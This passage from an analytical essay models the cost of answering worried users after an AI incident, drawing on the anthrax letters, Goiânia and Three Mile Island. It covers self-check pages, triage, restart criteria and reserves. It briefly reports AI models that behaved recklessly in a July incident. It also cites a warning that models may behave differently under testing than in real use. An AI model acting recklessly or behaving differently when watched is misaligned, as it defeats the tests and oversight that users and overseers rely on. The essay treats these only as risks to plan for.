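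Suppose an AI company has 10 million users, and after an incident 2 percent of them ask whether it affected their account. If employees check each account at $20, the 200,000 checks cost $4 million. If the company has already built a web page where users can log in and check for themselves, and the page settles 90 percent of requests at $0.10 each, those 180,000 requests cost $18,000. Employees handle the other 20,000 for $400,000, bringing the total to $418,000.

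The 90 percent is an assumption, but a plausible one, since the CDC's staff referred only 8 percent of anthrax calls to specialists. However, they answered the rest themselves, and a web page may satisfy fewer people than a conversation would.

A self-check is so easy that more users may make requests, but it also lowers the average cost of a request to $2.09. If the share of users making requests rose from 2 percent to about 19 percent, the company would spend about as much as it would have at 2 percent without the self-check.

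The company can estimate its peak staffing by assuming that the $20 check takes 20 minutes at $60 an hour, so one employee can do 21 in a seven-hour day. The CDC received about 7.8 percent of its five weeks of anthrax calls on the busiest day. If requests to the AI company followed the same pattern, about 15,500 people would ask for help on its busiest day. The company would need about 740 employees that day without the self-check, or 74 with it. With the self-check, 27 employees would be enough on an average day. Training the other 47 in advance for two days each, at the same hourly rate, would add about $40,000 and bring the budget to $458,000.

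News of an AI incident might reach every user within hours, so the real peak could be much sharper. If half of the requests came on the first day, the company would need about 480 employees even with the self-check. The company may do better to let some people wait, as long as it tells them when to expect an answer so that they don't keep phoning, as people did in Illinois.

### How many people would ask?

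The share of people who will seek help is the hardest number to estimate. About 11 percent of Goiânia's population went for screening. Stone cites an American poll in which 5 percent of people had spoken to a health care provider about anthrax, and an estimate that 200,000 people, about 0.07 percent of the population, called local health departments.

| Share who ask | Requests from 10 million users | Cost with human checks only | Cost with the self-check |
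| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.07 percent (anthrax calls) | 7,000 | $140,000 | $15,000 |
| 2 percent (the example) | 200,000 | $4 million | $418,000 |
| 5 percent (anthrax poll) | 500,000 | $10 million | $1.0 million |
| 11 percent (Goiânia) | 1.1 million | $22 million | $2.3 million |

The highest share is more than 150 times the lowest, so no single figure is reliable. The poll's figure may be too high, for the same reasons as in the polls on antibiotics, and some of the 5 percent may have mentioned anthrax during a visit already planned. The number of calls probably leaves out many people who asked a family doctor instead.

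Part of the difference is that anyone in Goiânia could plausibly have been exposed, while most Americans lived far from any contaminated mail. Many Goiânia residents also needed a certificate showing they were not contaminated. An AI incident would be more like Goiânia if employers or banks began to demand proof that an account was safe. It would be more like the anthrax letters if most users had never used the faulty feature.

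A company has more control over *N*, the number of people with a reason to ask, than over *s*, the share who do. If it announces that "some users" may be affected, all 10 million have a reason to ask. If it can truthfully say that the fault reached only people who connected an email account during one week in June, *N* may be 300,000. If 2 percent ask in either case, the number of requests falls from 200,000 to 6,000. Some people outside the group will ask anyway, but they'll have less reason to.

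### Where the comparison breaks down

Checking computer logs can establish who was exposed more quickly than a radiation check, because nobody has to travel or stand in line. But this works only if the logs exist and the right people can read them. The Future Society points out that confidentiality clauses usually keep AI developers and the businesses that use their models from seeing each other's data. Investigators often can't establish which system was involved or where else it is running.

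Logs can also be wrong or incomplete. Anthropic's first search of its own records missed an incident. Suppose that one in 1,000 of the 200,000 people who ask was really affected, and that the self-check misses 5 percent of those and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. It would reassure 10 affected people and flag about 2,190 people, 91 percent of them unaffected. The false alarms are manageable because employees can check them by hand. To limit the harm from the 10 misses, the page should say that the company has found no sign of a problem so far, and the company should repeat the check whenever it finds new records.

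Some harms are hard for users to detect. A user who took medical advice from a faulty model can reread the conversation but may not know whether the advice was bad. A human would have to answer many more questions than if users could check for themselves, and that person might need to be a doctor.

AI users also live all over the world, so a helpline has to work in many languages and at all hours. More importantly, every copy of a model can have the same fault. In Brazil, the authorities could send specialists to Goiânia because the rest of the country had no contamination to deal with. If thousands of businesses depend on one model, they'll all need extra staff on the same day and can't lend each other any. A company that also uses the model for customer service may have to shut that service down, so its self-check has to work without the model.

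### Triage and prepared answers

Stone proposed a three-step plan for keeping hospitals usable after a chemical, biological or radiological attack. Officials first use public messages to encourage low-risk people to stay home or go to a separate site, such as a school. Staff at the hospital door redirect low-risk people who come anyway, and doctors treat the remaining patients. An AI company could similarly start with a public notice and the self-check, then direct people who still need help to a helpline, which would pass only cases that show some sign of harm to investigators. The helpline should be separate because the investigators also have to contain the incident.

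Stone's plan sorts only the people who come forward, so it misses some of those most at risk, like the contaminated residents of Goiânia who stayed away from the stadium. An AI company with good logs can partly avoid this problem by contacting affected users directly.

Companies can draft much of their incident messaging in advance. Stone describes anthrax messages that the CDC had prepared with blanks for the place and date. He would add a line telling people who were not in the affected area, or who have no symptoms, not to seek care. Similar advice backfired in Goiânia, so such a message should include a way for people to check whether they were affected. For an AI incident, the prepared text could leave blanks for the dates, the features involved and the time of the next update. Microsoft advises organizations to decide before a crisis who needs to know and when.

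Stone also suggests pairing an expert with someone the public already trusts, such as a news anchor or an actor. This might help when people distrust the government, but it seems less useful for AI incidents, because an actor can't tell users what happened to their files.

Requests from unaffected people can still contain useful information. Microsoft lists a sudden increase in user reports among the signs of an AI incident. Helpline staff should therefore write down what callers describe, even when the self-check finds nothing. If 50 callers report the same strange email, the investigators may have missed something.

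### When may the system restart?

A suspended AI system also needs a clearance standard that sets the criteria for restarting it. Agreeing on those criteria beforehand may save more money than anything else in the plan. In the Los Angeles dirty-bomb model, the closure caused 97 percent of the first year's loss. If a suspension costs customers $2 million a day, a week of argument over whether the system is safe costs them $14 million, more than three times the cost of answering all 200,000 requests by hand.

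The Future Society recommends "circuit breakers", which halt a system when a risk passes a set limit. A company also has to know when to switch the system back on. Microsoft suggests repairing AI systems in stages, with conditions for entering and leaving each stage and a period of close monitoring afterward.

The number of tests matters, as it did for anthrax samples. If a system fails in one run out of 10,000, the chance of 30,000 clean runs is about 5 percent, so 30,000 clean tests would give the company 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below one in 10,000. But if 10 million people each use the system ten times a day, that rate could still mean 10,000 failures a day.

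The company could then return the system to 1 percent of its users, who would produce a million runs a day. Three days without a failure would lower the limit on the failure rate to about one in a million runs, or at most 100 failures a day once everyone was back. A hundred wrong calendar entries a day might be acceptable, but a hundred deleted databases would not be. Somani and colleagues warn that models may behave differently in tests than in real use, which is another reason to watch a small group of users first. Those users should know they are part of a trial.

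The criteria should also require some account of the cause. In July, Anthropic could have met a rule that only required closing the open internet connection, even though it did not yet recognize how recklessly its models had behaved. But requiring a complete explanation could keep a system off indefinitely, because nobody may ever fully explain why a model did something. Requiring proof of zero spores could keep a building closed in the same way. If the cause stays unclear, the company could restart the system with fewer powers, for example without internet access.

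The best time to settle all this is before an incident. Afterward, the company loses money every day the system is off, and a regulator who lets it restart will get the blame if it fails again.

### How much to hold in reserve

A government or company cannot prepare for every AI incident it can imagine. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) suggest favoring capabilities that would help in many possible futures, along with cheap protection against the worst ones. The self-check, prepared messages and trained staff are capabilities of this kind, because they would help after a leak, a break-in or a false rumor. For the worst cases, such as one that needs a response as large as Goiânia's, a company could buy insurance or sign a contract with a call center rather than keep $22 million in the bank.

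Mengesha and colleagues also tried their method on 13 of 65 government capabilities. Mobilizing institutions ranked near the top under most of their rules, but when they counted only measures that would stop a crisis outright, it qualified in just 4 percent of scenarios. They don't put much weight on these early rankings, but a helpline would probably show a similar pattern, since it would help in many incidents without stopping any.

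Suppose the self-check costs $200,000 a year to build and maintain. It saves about $3.6 million per incident in the example, so it is worth having if the yearly chance of an incident is above 5.6 percent. If 11 percent of users asked, a 1 percent yearly chance would be enough. If only 0.07 percent asked, the self-check would cost more than it saved even with an incident every year, and a few trained employees would be the better choice.

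Several companies could share a reserve, but only if their incidents are independent. Suppose ten companies each have an independent 10 percent chance a year of needing $418,000. A fund of $1.25 million, enough for three companies, will cover everyone in about 99 years out of 100. But if all ten use the same model and it fails, they need $4.18 million at once.

#### After a second incident

A company that has just paid for one incident should refill its reserve promptly and increase what it sets aside each year. With the starting figures used earlier for a new hazard, a second accident raises the estimated rate from 0.025 to 0.036 a year. The expected yearly cost would then stay the same only if the share of users who ask fell by 30 percent, and there is little evidence that people start out less frightened the second time.

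Trust in the self-check may change even more than the share of users who ask. If the company said after the first incident that it had fixed the fault, and the fault then returned, many users would want to speak to a person. If the self-check settled only half of the 200,000 requests instead of 90 percent, the cost would rise from $418,000 to about $2 million. But a company that answered accurately the first time could spend less on the second incident, because its users would know where to look and its staff would know what to do.

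### A backlash to avoid or a warning to use

One argument for better AI incident plans, made in Just Security's *The United States Must Avoid AI's Chernobyl Moment*, is that one large disaster could turn the public against AI and stall it for a generation, as happened with nuclear power. The article cites an analysis that associates Three Mile Island with a 72 percent decline in reactor construction worldwide. Its remedies include response plans that government and industry agree on in advance and a central system for reporting incidents.

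The association probably overstates the accident's effect, since American utilities were already canceling reactors. But even an effect much smaller than 72 percent would be expensive in such a large industry.

Others who work on AI policy see a limited accident as a "warning shot" that could persuade voters and officials to take the larger risks seriously. They also look at Three Mile Island. American support for building more nuclear plants fell from about 60 percent to about 45 percent right after the accident. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a near-meltdown and a cover-up, had opened less than two weeks earlier. They argue that people who want lasting safety rules should have proposals and political allies ready before an accident, because public attention may not last and hurried laws may do little. The American radar plan of 1956 supports the advice to have proposals ready.

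A company worried about a backlash and a campaigner could agree on most of a helpline's work, since neither gains much if 200,000 unaffected people spend a week wondering about their bank accounts. They may disagree about what else the helpline should say, because the company will want to add that its systems are safe and the campaigner might prefer that callers stay worried.

The helpline should tell callers only whether the incident affected them. It should not debate whether stricter rules are needed, since a person whose files are untouched may still be right to want them. The company should publish its evidence on future risk elsewhere, where outside experts can challenge it.

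### Does reassurance take money from prevention?

Money a company spends on answering worried users can't be spent on preventing the next incident, which is a serious objection to a large reserve. If $4 million of extra security would lower the chance of a $1 billion incident by more than 0.4 percentage points, the security is the better use of the money.

That objection is much weaker against a budget of $458,000. People will have questions even if the company hasn't planned for them, and without a plan it may have to take engineers away from containing the incident to answer them. Some of the spending also helps the investigation, because investigators can use the logs behind a self-check to find affected users. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) ranks developing incident response frameworks and playbooks third for cost-effectiveness. This gives some support for planning the response, though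 the playbooks it describes are mainly about containing and repairing systems, not calming users.

A second objection is that reassurance dulls alarm that people ought to feel. This can happen when the reassurance is wrong, as it was at Brentwood. Accurate answers are less dangerous, partly because they seldom calm people much, as was the case at Love Canal.

The risk is greatest if the company that caused the incident also decides who counts as "affected", because it has an interest in defining the word narrowly and closing cases quickly. An outside auditor could examine by hand the records of 500 randomly chosen people whom the self-check had cleared. At $20 each, that would cost $10,000. If the auditor found no mistakes, the company could be 95 percent confident that fewer than about one in 170 of the people it had reassured were affected. If it had cleared 180,000 people, more than 1,000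 of them could still be affected, so a company that wanted to promise more would have to pay for a larger sample.
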